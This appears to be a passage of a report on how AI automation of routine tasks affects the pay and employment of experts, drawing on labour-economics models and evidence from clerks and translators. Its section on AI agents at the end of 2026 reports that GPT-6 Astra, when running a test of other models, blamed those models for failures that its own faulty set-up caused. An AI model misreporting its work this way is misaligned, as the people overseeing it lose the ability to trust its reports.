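# Whether expert skills stay valuable when AI does the routine work

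## What the human-in-the-loop model says about expert work

In the human-in-the-loop model, an AI system produces most of the output and a person directs, checks or approves it. Economists, employers and professional bodies often cite this model when they predict that experts will stay valuable as AI improves. They expect AI to take over routine work, which follows known patterns and can be specified in advance, such as writing standard reports, reading scans for common findings, or writing ordinary code. They expect experts to spend their time framing the problem, combining the pieces of work, checking the result and taking responsibility for it.

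Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, already runs part of its maintenance work this way. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, describe how engineers with graduate degrees used to read a factory's sensor data and help tickets, write a report recommending repairs, and translate it into the client's language. An AI tool now summarises the data, drafts the recommendations and translates the report, and the engineer corrects the draft. The average time per report has reportedly halved.

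Economists call each step in such a job a task, and the job itself a task bundle, meaning a set of tasks that one worker must be able to do. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes two cases. In a weak bundle, the employer can cheaply split off a task, give it to a machine and leave a narrower job behind. In a strong bundle, the tasks stay together, so AI improves the work and the person keeps the whole job. Notes on a talk at Princeton list what can hold a bundle together: actions that must be synchronised, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that an employer can measure only together. An engineer who learns a plant's quirks by reading its sensor data, and writes better recommendations as a result, has a strong bundle. Labour markets, as Garicano and colleagues put it, price jobs and not tasks, so a list of the tasks AI can perform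 is not enough to forecast which jobs will disappear.

In this literature, expertise is skill that a task requires and that only some workers have. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both do necessary work preventing collisions, but Acemoglu and colleagues put the typical pay of American controllers at about $145,000 a year and that of crossing guards at around $40,000. A crossing guard needs a few days of training at most, while a controller needs years, so a shortage of controllers is hard to fill.

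As drafts become easier to produce, the model's supporters expect judgement, integration and accountability to become scarce. Judgement is deciding what is worth doing and how good each possible outcome would be, rather than predicting what will happen. If the maintenance tool predicts that a motor will fail within a month, deciding whether to stop a production line this week to replace it takes judgement. Integration is fitting separate pieces of work together and to the circumstances of the case, here the plant's shift pattern, its stock of spare parts and the other machines on the line. Accountability means that a person or firm must explain an outcome and bear the legal, financial or professional consequences. All three depend on verification, which is checking whether a piece of output is correct and fit for its purpose.

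### The conditions the model needs

For experts to stay both valuable and numerous, five things have to hold together:

1. AI leaves part of the job undone, or somebody forbids it to do that part.
2. The remaining work needs skill that few people have.
3. The person improves on the machine's output.
4. Experts keep the skill and pass it on.
5. Customers want enough of the product to employ the people who have the skill.

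If AI leaves no part of the work for a person to do, there is no job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a small example when it tested AI models on its staff's regular work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It dropped basic chart-making from the test because one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Other work stays with people because AI isn't permitted to do it, rather than because it lacks the ability. When OpenAI demonstrated Operator, an early agent for online errands, it handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details, according to Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*. Typing a card number is easy, so the user will keep that step only as long as the rule requires it.

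An employer may also need a person without needing an expert. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI tool for aircraft maintenance that watches through a camera on the technician's hard hat and gives step-by-step instructions. A human is still in the loop because somebody has to do the repair, but anyone handy and willing to follow directions could do it. Airlines would then have little reason to keep paying a certified mechanic's wage, a median of $79,000 in 2024.

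Checking is worth paying for only if it catches errors or adds something. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe "Maya", an accountant at a restaurant chain whose managers gave her three months to build a live revenue dashboard in software she had never used. ChatGPT wrote the code. She could not have written it herself, but by comparing the results with her own spreadsheets and the company's accounts, she noticed when the AI returned figures for a whole fiscal year instead of the days she had asked for. Her review worked because she already had the right answers from another source. Somebody reviewing a new design or an untried legal argument has no such benchmark. A reviewer who is no better than the AI may do harm as well as cost money. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that in experiments, people and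 AI combined without much thought often do worse than the stronger of the two alone.

Expert skills slowly disappear if nobody renews them. Rousse and Scapini fear that AI will remove the entry-level jobs where people develop the judgement they need to supervise it. Experienced workers may also lose their skills through disuse, one of the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The problem can look like success at first, because existing experts become scarcer as fewer juniors replace them. In an economic model, *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) finds that the bundle of tasks that protects a top job can survive while the less expert role that used to perform the automated task disappears.

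When a tool makes experts faster, the number a firm needs depends on how much demand grows. Suppose ten engineers each finish two reports a day, 20 in all, and a tool halves the time per report, so that each can finish four. If clients still want 20, the firm needs five engineers. If lower prices bring in orders for 30, it needs seven or eight. It needs more than the original ten only if orders exceed 40. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Elasticity differs greatly between products. Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, considers demand for healthcare, education and computer code almost limitless, but recalls that farming fell from about 35 per cent of American employment in 1900 to around 1 per cent in 2022, and that this was not because people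 ate less.

### Output, pay and numbers

In the case of 30 orders, output rises by half while the number of experts falls by about a quarter. Forecasts about the "value of expertise" often conflate these two changes. They also tend to conflate them with the wage per expert, which depends on how many other people could do the remaining work.

Between 2000 and 2018, the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by around 60 per cent, while their average earnings fell relative to those of other workers. Acemoglu and colleagues think ride-hailing apps probably explain both changes. The apps removed the need to know the streets or hold a city taxi licence, so almost any adult with a car and a smartphone could do the work. Every car still had a human driver, and the human-in-the-loop model was a success if judged by the number of jobs, but not for drivers who had spent years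 learning the city.

"Deskilling" causes similar confusion, since it can mean that people lose a skill or that their job comes to require less of it. Either can happen without the other. London cab drivers spend years memorising the city's streets, and they did not forget them when navigation apps arrived, but the work stopped depending on that knowledge. A pilot who seldom lands by hand may lose the skill even though the job still requires it. When a job comes to require less skill, the change shows up in wages and hiring, but when people lose a skill, the loss may stay hidden until somebody needs it.

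### The main positions

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, makes the best-known hopeful case. He argues that computers took over the rule-following work of clerks and machine operators and made information easier to get, which raised the value of people who decide what to do with it, such as doctors, lawyers and engineers. AI could reverse this pattern by helping people with a moderate amount of training make decisions now reserved for an elite. His precedent, which predates AI, is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who diagnoses patients and prescribes drugs, which only physicians once did. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900. Autor also cites early experiments, including one in which customer-service novices with an AI assistant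 reached in three months the level that otherwise took ten.

Autor does not think AI lets just anyone do expert work. An amateur who replaces a fuse box by following an online video is in danger as soon as the box differs from the one in the video. He presents his account as a scenario societies could bring about, not a forecast. That scenario is mainly good news for people below the top of a profession. If more workers can do part of a doctor's job, care becomes cheaper and the doctor's skill less scarce, which Autor counts as a benefit.

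Autor has since worked with Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson to turn this into an argument about which AI to build. They argue that a tool that replaces an expert must be nearly flawless, while one that assists an expert, such as a stethoscope, can be useful without being so reliable. They expect AI to be more effective, in many jobs, at extending human judgement than at replacing it. They also sort technologies by their effect on workers, and consider only those that create new expert tasks clearly good for labour. Tools that let less trained people do an expert's existing work create opportunities for some workers and expose others to competition. Even the Schneider tool, one of their favoured examples, might have both effects, and they have no data on what it has done to wages. They doubt that firms left to themselves will build enough of the tools that help workers, because firms see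 more profit in automation.

In *WTF is pro-Worker AI*, the economist Joshua Gans objects to the underlying definition of "pro-worker". He points out that expanding what workers can do usually makes expertise less scarce, and scarcity is a large part of why expertise pays. Mass literacy destroyed the premium that the few literate workers had earned, yet nobody calls it bad for workers. His criticism of the label seems right, but it doesn't refute the prediction about incumbents, because Gans agrees that a tool that spreads expert ability can lower the incomes of those who had it first.

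Harry Braverman, an American Marxist who had worked as a coppersmith, gave an older and darker account in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that managers have their own reasons to remove skill from work, whatever the machine makes possible. Dividing a craft into parts lets an employer pay for skilled labor only on the parts that need it. It also moves knowledge of the work, and therefore control over it, from the workshop to the office. Braverman's main example was Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer whose *Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) called for managers to plan each man's work at least a day ahead and give him written instructions. A follower of Braverman would expect airlines to choose the hard-hat camera over a tool that made mechanics more capable, even if both were available.

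History partly supports him. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, when factories took over their trade. But Acemoglu and colleagues also cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940, and after 1980 much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial. Some jobs came to require less skill while new skilled jobs appeared, often for different people.

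Others see the human in the loop as a stage on the way to full automation. In 2025, Axios raised the possibility that the promise of a human in the loop would prove "just a placeholder". Taxi driving is again an example, since apps removed the need for street knowledge and driverless cars are now replacing drivers. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over tasks one at a time, as AI passes the human standard on each. Even Rousse and Scapini, who argue that experts can become "orchestrators" of AI, leave open whether that role will last. Much of the disagreement is about whether new expert tasks appear faster than AI takes over old ones. The rest is about tasks that people may choose to keep even when a machine could do them.

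### What AI agents can do at the end of 2026

"Routine" work in this debate can be complex. An AI agent is a system that carries out a series of steps on its own, using software much as a person would. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's account of a model released in 2026, lists the model's uses as including filling in forms, updating customer records, analysing scientific data, and building and testing a website. The model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

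AI agents are also completing more of the longer tasks. In September OpenAI reported that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, though the company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's later estimate that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring the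 training of new models to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished ones.

In Epoch's tests, AI models still fall short of the standard that the group applies to its own staff. The best models in October met 65 per cent of the criteria, and Hong and colleagues stress that an employee who handed in such work would have to redo it. Stronger models also fell short a month later, when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six met the employee standard. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about those models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them.

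## Whether AI removes the easy or the hard part of a job

The figures from Epoch and OpenAI give some idea of how much of a job AI can do, but pay and employment also depend on which part it does. When a machine takes over the same share of two jobs, pay can rise in one and fall in the other. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) attribute the difference to the skill that the remaining tasks require.

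Around 1980, American accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a great deal of routine work. Accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, compiled inventories and computed prices. Over the next four decades, computers took over much of this work in both jobs, but the work that remained differed. Accounting clerks still had to solve problems and make decisions, which required specialised knowledge. Inventory clerks still had to count, stock and weigh things. Most economic accounts of automation imply that the two groups should have fared alike, because machines displaced similar skills and tasks in both jobs.

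### How the model works

Autor and Thompson rank workers and tasks on a single scale of expertise, and workers can do only tasks at or below their own level. On a scale from 0 to 100, for example, a worker at level 60 can do a task graded 45, but a worker at level 45 cannot do one graded 60. Below the scale are generic tasks, such as greeting customers or packing light boxes, which almost any adult can do without training. Some of these are very hard to automate, and in the model machines never do them. A task is "easy" here if it is easy to find a person who can do it.

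Every job in the model is a strong bundle, meaning that an employer cannot split up its tasks. A worker must be able to do every task in the job that a machine does not do, so the hardest of those tasks determines who qualifies.

Suppose a technical job's hardest task has grade 60 and a simpler job's hardest task has grade 20. At first, 40 per cent of workers qualify for the technical job and 80 per cent for the simpler one, and machines can do trained work up to grade 10. The machines then improve until they can do trained work up to grade 30.

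In the technical job, machines now do more of the easier tasks that require training, and workers spend the time saved on the rest. Each worker produces more, and still only 40 per cent of the workforce can do the job, so pay rises. In the simpler job, only generic tasks remain, so everybody now qualifies, including the fifth of the workforce that didn't before. Employment jumps as new people enter, and pay drops to the level of other jobs that anyone can do. The entrants are better off than before, but the workers who had trained for the job lose the extra pay their training earned.

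If machines keep improving, pay in the technical job keeps rising until they reach grade 60 and can do the hardest task, and then it drops too. In this model, rising pay is therefore not a sign that an expert's job is safe.

Autor and Thompson predict that pay rises and employment falls when automation removes the easy tasks in a job, and that the reverse happens when it removes the hard tasks. Pay and employment move in opposite directions because a change in the skill requirement changes the supply of qualified people. A change in demand would move them together. For example, if firms wanted more inventories taken, they would hire more clerks and have to pay them more. The direction of pay and employment is therefore a rough test of whether a real occupation's skill requirement has changed. American taxi drivers fit the prediction for jobs that lose their hard tasks, since their number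 grew while their relative pay fell.

The formal model supports only a weak version of the prediction that employment falls. Because the hardest task sets the entry requirement, removing easier ones disqualifies nobody. Employment in the technical job stays the same and falls only relative to jobs that have opened up to everyone. Autor and Thompson's stronger claim, that fewer people qualify when easy tasks go, depends on a looser definition of skill. A fast bookkeeper who was only passable at solving problems might have been worth employing when half the job was bookkeeping, but not once that half was gone. Their data analysis also differs from the model, because it uses the average expertise of a job's tasks instead of the expertise of the hardest one.

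### The two clerks

The clerks' record matches both predictions. Pay is adjusted for inflation, and the accounting group includes bookkeepers and auditing clerks.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Change | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.538 million | 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

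In 1980 inventory clerks earned about 9 per cent more per hour than accounting clerks, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned 46 per cent more. Growing demand alone cannot explain why the number of inventory clerks rose while their relative pay fell. More warehouses would account for the extra jobs, but employers competing for clerks should then have had to pay them more.

Individual accounting clerks earned much more in 2018 than in 1980, but the occupation as a whole earned about 5 per cent less. Its combined hourly pay, which is the number of jobs multiplied by the hourly wage, fell from about $21.2 million to about $20.2 million. For inventory clerks, the same total rose from $7.7 million to $18.4 million, while the number of people sharing it nearly tripled. Whether an accounting clerk's expertise kept its value after 1980 therefore depended on whether she stayed in the occupation.

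### Evidence from 303 occupations

To find out whether the pattern holds more widely, Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that did not depend on pay or on their own opinion of each task, so they used the wording of official job descriptions. Specialists coin words for things they often discuss and outsiders rarely do, so a description that needs rare words from a single field probably describes expert work. For example, a reader who sees "elasticity" can guess that the subject is economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it counts for less because it appears in law, medicine and literature. The word frequencies come from a guide to 60,000 samples of American school and college reading, in which "luminance" appears about once in ten million words, nearly a thousand times less often than "color".

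This method is crude. "Mop" is rare in textbooks too, and Autor and Thompson corrected such cases with a list of 3,000 words that fourth-graders know. Official descriptions of managers' work are full of vague everyday phrases about improving efficiency, and among managers a higher score goes with somewhat lower pay. Across all occupations, though, the scores look sensible. Proofreaders are a quarter of the way up the ranking and electricians three-quarters. An occupation that scored one standard deviation higher paid roughly 18 per cent more in 1980 and 36 per cent more in 2018 (16 and 31 log points).

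Autor and Thompson then compared the government's task lists for 1977 and 2018. The two lists rarely describe the same task in the same words, so they used a language model to represent each description as a point, with similar meanings close together. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. They set the cut-off for a close match by checking 600 proposed matches by hand. File clerks, for example, stopped operating keypunches and started entering data into computer systems. Proofreaders no longer had to place proof and copy side by side on a reading board, and the average expertise required by their remaining tasks rose. Dispatchers no longer rerouted telegraph circuits, which had taken more expertise than most of their work, and their average fell.

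Across 303 occupations, when the expertise an occupation required grew by a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade and its number of tasks was held constant, its pay grew by about 1.8 per cent more than elsewhere and its employment by about 5 per cent less. A tenth of a standard deviation is about a thirteenth of the gap in expertise between proofreaders and electricians. Changes in the number of tasks had a separate effect, similar to a change in demand, with pay and employment moving in the same direction. Occupations whose task lists grew by 10 per cent saw pay rise by about 3 per cent and employment by about 14 per cent.

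These are tendencies across the whole labour market and a poor guide to any single profession. On their own, changes in expertise account for less than 4 per cent of the variation in pay growth between occupations and little more than 2 per cent of the variation in employment growth.

Such a correlation could also arise if, for example, employers gave harder tasks to occupations that were already gaining better-paid staff. Autor and Thompson therefore calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if the only change had been the loss of all the routine tasks on its 1977 list. Relative to their broad occupational groups, 173 occupations stood to gain expertise and 127 to lose it. Pay moved as the model predicts in both sets, and by similar amounts. This helps explain the old puzzle of why pay often held up in occupations full of routine work even as those occupations shrank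 in the computer age.

The evidence on employment is weaker. In the full sample, the calculation did not predict which occupations would grow or shrink, and it did so only after Autor and Thompson dropped four occupations in which employment had collapsed: telephone operators, textile machine operators, office machine operators, and operators of lathes and milling machines. They had already excluded typists, bank tellers and mail carriers because every task listed for those jobs was routine, which left no remaining tasks whose expertise they could measure.

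The model assumes that some work always remains for a person, which is a fair reason to set such occupations aside. But these are the cases in which that assumption came closest to failing, and someone forecasting the effects of AI can't exclude them in advance the way someone looking back from 2018 can.

### What the model leaves out

Autor and Thompson's predictions all compare occupations with one another, so their estimates cannot show whether automation raised or lowered pay across the economy. In their model, automation always increases total output but never makes every worker better off.

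The model also assumes that the elasticity of demand is above one, meaning that when a job's output becomes cheaper, customers buy so much more of it that total spending on it rises. If demand were less elastic, removing easy tasks could hurt the experts, because firms might need fewer of them, as with the engineers whose tool halved the time per report. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that this may be why the number of accounting clerks fell.

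Such a fall in demand would normally reduce pay too. But average pay can rise because the least skilled clerks leave first, even if nobody who stays gets a raise. Likewise, average pay can fall in an occupation that becomes easier to enter, either because employers cut the pay of experienced workers or because the newcomers earn less. Autor and Thompson tried to separate these two effects. Their data suggest that both occurred, but the estimates were too imprecise to show how much each contributed, which an expert deciding whether to stay in a profession would need to know.

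The single scale of expertise is the other large simplification. In the model, two people who qualify for a job do it equally well, so the automation of a task affects both in the same way. In practice, one accountant may be excellent with spreadsheets and poor with clients, while a colleague is the reverse. (The model also gives no weight to how well people do the remaining tasks, which is the starting point of the O-ring model, where one weak step can spoil the whole product.)

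### Who gains and who loses within a job

In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2026) model workers as having a separate level of skill for each kind of task, rather than ranking them on a single scale. Each worker chooses an occupation that suits their combination of skills. When a machine takes over a task, workers divide the time they save among their other tasks in proportion to the time those already took. For example, if a job's four tasks take 20, 40, 10 and 30 per cent of the working week and AI takes over the first, the other three then take 50, 12.5 and 37.5 per cent.

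When AI takes over one of a worker's tasks, the effect on her pay depends on how good she was at that task compared with the ones she keeps. In logarithms, the change in pay is the share of her time that the lost task took, multiplied by the difference between her average skill in the remaining tasks and her skill in the lost one. Suppose the lost task took 20 per cent of her time and she was about 65 per cent more productive at it than at the others, a difference of 0.5 in logarithms. Her pay falls by 0.2 times 0.5, or about 10 per cent. A colleague with the opposite strengths gains about 10 per cent. Changes across the whole occupation also affect both workers' pay, through higher productivity, lower prices and the machine's share of the revenue.

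Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 task descriptions into 38 kinds of task and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each kind. They inferred people's skills from the jobs and wages recorded in a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979. For example, if someone has worked both as a software engineer, who mostly codes, and as an economist, who codes and writes, the difference in her pay is some evidence of how well she writes. They then calculated how wages would change if language models automated part of each kind of task, using published ratings of how many of its component tasks AI could do unaided.

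In their projection, workers in moderately exposed occupations gain on average, because AI relieves them of work they are not especially good at. Workers in highly exposed occupations lose on average, because AI takes over the work that drew them to the job. Individual outcomes vary widely, and the biggest gains and the biggest losses both go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Many of those who lose stay because the other jobs that would suit them have changed in the same way.

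In an earlier version of the paper, Freund and Mann (2025) found that office workers who were best at processing records lost most, while colleagues who were better at dealing with customers or coordinating work gained. The people who gained most had avoided office jobs because they were poor at processing records, but could now take them. In that version the typical loser left the occupation, whereas in the newer one many losers are stuck in it, so the details seem to depend on how Freund and Mann set up the model.

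In the projection, the return to analytical skill falls, while the returns to social skill and non-routine manual skill rise. This conflicts with the common view that analytical professionals are the safest. Because high earners tend to have more analytical skill, the gains go disproportionately to people on low wages, though the effect is mild. Within the same law firm or bank, someone valued for handling clients may do well while a brilliant analyst does badly.

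No one has yet observed these projected outcomes. Skills in the model are fixed, so the record-processor can never learn to deal with customers. The ratings of what AI can do date from 2023, before agents could complete tasks lasting hours, and newer ratings would probably move many jobs from moderate towards high exposure. The finding most likely to hold after such revisions is that the same tool can raise one expert's pay and lower a colleague's.

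### Translators and the correction of machine output

Translators have worked with capable machines for longer than most experts, and much of their work now closely follows the human-in-the-loop model. The Financial Times newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* (2026) describes how agencies that used to pay freelances to translate subtitles from scratch now have a machine produce the first version and pay people to correct it. The trade calls this machine translation post-editing. In Garicano and colleagues' terms, translation turned out to be a weak bundle because agencies could cheaply separate drafting from correcting.

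Rates fell steeply. Petr Čermoch, who translates television programmes from English into Czech, told the newspaper that one large agency cut its offer from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts said agencies in her field had cut their rates per word by about half.

A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean lower earnings, since a translator who works twice as fast at half the rate earns the same per hour. But a subtitler whose rate has fallen to $1.50 per minute of video has to finish more than three times as many minutes to keep the same hourly income. If correcting the machine's work only doubles his speed, his hourly income falls by 40 per cent. The translators the newspaper interviewed said that careful correction saves far less time than agencies suppose. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese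 in Taiwan, has to compare the original with the machine's version, which he called "two or three times harder than pure translation work".

These accounts come from a few people, but American wage data are consistent with them. According to the Financial Times, translators' pay relative to the economy-wide average peaked around 2010, when Google Translate was becoming popular, and has declined since. It is now consistently below the average for the first time. Employment of translators used to grow steeply, but growth slowed sharply around 2010, and employment has fallen markedly in the past five years. Translators' share of all American jobs is almost 20 per cent below its peak.

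Because timing alone would not show that machines were responsible, Llanos-Paredes and Frey, economic historians at Oxford, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google released Translate as an app in 2010. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more, and the result held up under several checks meant to rule out other causes. In an essay on the research, Frey estimates that there would otherwise have been about 28,000 more translator jobs created between 2010 and 2023. Most of these were new jobs that never appeared rather than existing jobs that were cut, since the occupation was still growing for much of the period.

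Machines may have taken the hard part of translators' work, or they may have reduced demand for translators. The Financial Times gives the first explanation, that AI took over the creative problem of conveying meaning in another language and left a more routine and less specialised job. Many experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse post-editing work and that less skilled people are taking their place. Falling pay and the entry of less skilled workers are what Autor and Thompson would expect when a job loses its expert tasks.

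They would also expect translators' employment to rise, as it did among taxi drivers. Instead, translators have lost both pay and jobs, which is usually a sign of falling demand.

Two other studies support this reading. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* finds that customers of a large online marketplace bought fewer human translations after Google moved its translator to neural networks around 2016 and 2017. Purchases fell both across the market and for individual translators. Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that better machine translation also reduced employers' demand for foreign-language skills, including Spanish, Chinese and German, in other occupations, where agencies had not reorganised the work into drafting and correcting.

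The model could still be right about part of the market. The American figures cover only employees, and freelancers do much of the post-editing, so some new entrants may not appear in them. But the number of new translation projects on the main online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, so a large uncounted rise in freelance work is unlikely. In the model, employment can also shrink gradually once an occupation has opened up to everyone, but only after an initial jump, and the American figures show no jump.

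It is also unclear whether correcting a machine takes less skill than translating. If Rawson is right, doing it properly takes at least as much. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) mentions claims of a talent shortage in subtitling, one of the areas where low-paid post-editing has spread furthest. If almost anyone could do the work well, agencies should have no trouble finding people. But the shortage may only mean that few competent people will work for $1.50 a minute. Translators also have an obvious interest in saying that checking is difficult. Several of the 19 professionals interviewed for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) worried that machine tools were encroaching on the verification that translation needs.

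Customers may have stopped paying for good post-editing, even though the skill may be as rare as ever. Raw machine translation costs almost nothing, so no customer will pay more to have it corrected than the remaining errors would cost them. As machines improve, they leave fewer errors and this limit falls, even if finding the last few takes an excellent translator. The Financial Times reports that more companies are now content with raw machine output and have begun to drop the human editor. For these companies' texts, translation now belongs with telephone operation among the cases that Autor and Thompson had to set aside.

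The evidence therefore fits falling demand better than a simple loss of expert tasks, though both have probably happened in subtitling. Cheaper translation has not brought in enough new business to make up for the work now done by machines. According to Frey, the American translation industry's revenue grew about 10 per cent, from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. American consumer prices rose by about 18 per cent over the same years, so unless his figures already allow for inflation, revenue fell in real terms. People surely read far more translated text than they did in 2012, but they get much of it free from a machine, and pay and employment have fallen.

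Some language professionals have done better. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* describes technology-related employment in the language industry as quite healthy, so a translator who can also manage the software may find that skill in demand. Freund and Mann would predict something similar for people whose strengths lie outside the automated task.

Translation may also be a special case, because a translator receives text and delivers text, as a language model does, and few other professions match the technology so exactly. The Financial Times contrasts translators with experienced software developers, for whom AI has taken over the laborious typing of code and left more time for design and coordination. These developers resemble the accounting clerks, and under Autor and Thompson's model, those who remain should see their pay rise while the occupation becomes harder to enter.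 Employment data by age can help test this prediction. But the comparison holds only as long as customers still want a person to do the rest of the work, and many translation customers decided they could manage without the skilled part that was left to translators.

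## Why the tasks left to people can become worth more

Autor and Thompson's model leaves out how well people do their tasks, which matters a lot in expert work. A lawyer may draft an otherwise excellent contract and still harm the client by getting one date wrong. In such work, automating some tasks can make the others more valuable because the expert has more time to do them well.

The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer multiplied the quality of the steps in production instead of adding them up. If a product takes ten steps and each goes right 99 per cent of the time, about 90 per cent of the products are sound. At 95 per cent per step, only 60 per cent are. A small advantage at each step therefore makes a large difference to the finished product. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven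 Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, illustrates the idea with a cook who follows most but not all of the steps in a recipe. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025) models a firm's output as its workers' outputs multiplied together, so when one worker improves, an improvement by another becomes worth more.

### A job with four tasks

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's idea to a single worker's job. The worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks she does by hand, and she does a task better the more time she gives it. When a machine takes over a task, she has more time for the rest. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

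Imas sets out the algebra. A job has n tasks and the worker has h hours. Her quality in a task is a times the hours she spends on it, and since all tasks count equally, she does best to divide her time evenly. A machine does a task at quality θ (theta), for a rent of r. When machines do k of the tasks, the job's output is

θ^k × (a × h ÷ (n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a job has four tasks, and a and h are both 1, so the worker's quality in each task equals the share of her time it gets. Without machines, she gives each task a quarter of her time, and output is the product of her four qualities, 0.25⁴, or about 0.0039. If a free machine takes over one task and does it exactly as well as she did, she can give each of the other three a third of her time. Her quality in each of them rises by a third, so output rises to (4/3)³, or about 2.37, times its old level.

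Even a machine that does a task worse than a person could be worth using. The table shows how good a free machine must be for output to rise when it is given one more task.

| Tasks she still does | Her quality in each | Machine quality needed to take over one more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.148 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A machine less than half as good as the worker can take over the first task, because the time it frees improves her work on the other three enough to make up for its poor work. When only the last task is left, she has nothing else to spend freed time on, so the machine has to match what she can do with her full attention. She would keep the task if the machine's quality were 0.9, even though it would do the task far better than she did when she had three others to attend to.

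Suppose machines do three tasks and a worker does the last one. Her task is a bottleneck, meaning that its quality limits the value of the whole product. Because output is the quality of her work multiplied by the quality of each machine's, her work becomes more valuable as the machines improve. If all three machines improve in quality from 0.5 to 0.9, her work is worth almost six times as much. For this reason, Gans and Goldfarb find that labour income can rise when automation is partial. In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) reach a related result for a whole economy, whose productivity is especially sensitive to bottleneck tasks that few people do.

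But her pay also depends on what the firm could do without her. The most it would pay her is what it would lose by giving the last task to a machine as well. If machines are free and their quality is θ, that loss is θ³ − θ⁴. It is 0.063 when quality is 0.5, peaks at 0.105 when quality is 0.75, then falls to 0.073 at 0.9 and zero at 1, even though output keeps rising. If the firm has to rent its machines, keeping her saves the rent on one, so she can still earn up to that rent when quality is 1, but less if quality rises further. Gans similarly warns in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because the worker may contribute more while the firm's alternative to her improves.

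The size of these gains depends heavily on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. If it rose with the square root of time, automating the first task would raise output by 54 per cent instead of 137 per cent. If extra time made no difference to quality, there would be no gain. Employers may also want more work rather than better work. Translation agencies cut their rates and left translators to get through more text instead of giving each sentence more care. Gans would like researchers to record how workers spend their time before and after they adopt AI, and how well they do the remaining tasks. Until someone does this on a large scale, the case for the focus mechanism rests more on logic than on measurement.

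### Why automation can come all at once

When machines cost money, a firm may automate nothing for years and then automate most of a job at once. Suppose each machine in the four-task job has a quality of 0.5 and a rent of 0.02, measured in output. Automating one task adds about 0.015, less than the rent, so a firm that considers the tasks one at a time automates none of them. Automating three adds 0.121, more than their combined rent of 0.06. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to adopt several machines together, and that this can happen suddenly even when the machines improve smoothly.

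Firms have most to gain from automating the last task left in a job. Imas imagines a task that costs $10 million to automate. Automating it saves the firm the worker's whole wage if it is her only task, but if she has 19 others, the firm still has to employ her. He therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who combine research, data analysis, presentations and dealing with clients. The usual measures of exposure, based on the share of a job's tasks that AI can do, rank the consultants as more exposed.

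This should reassure consultants only for a while. As AI takes over more of their tasks, their job becomes more like the truck driver's, with only a few core tasks left and a large reward for automating them. As a reader commented under Imas's essay, the model implies that such workers become more and more valuable until they suddenly stop being valuable.

### Why higher output need not mean more jobs

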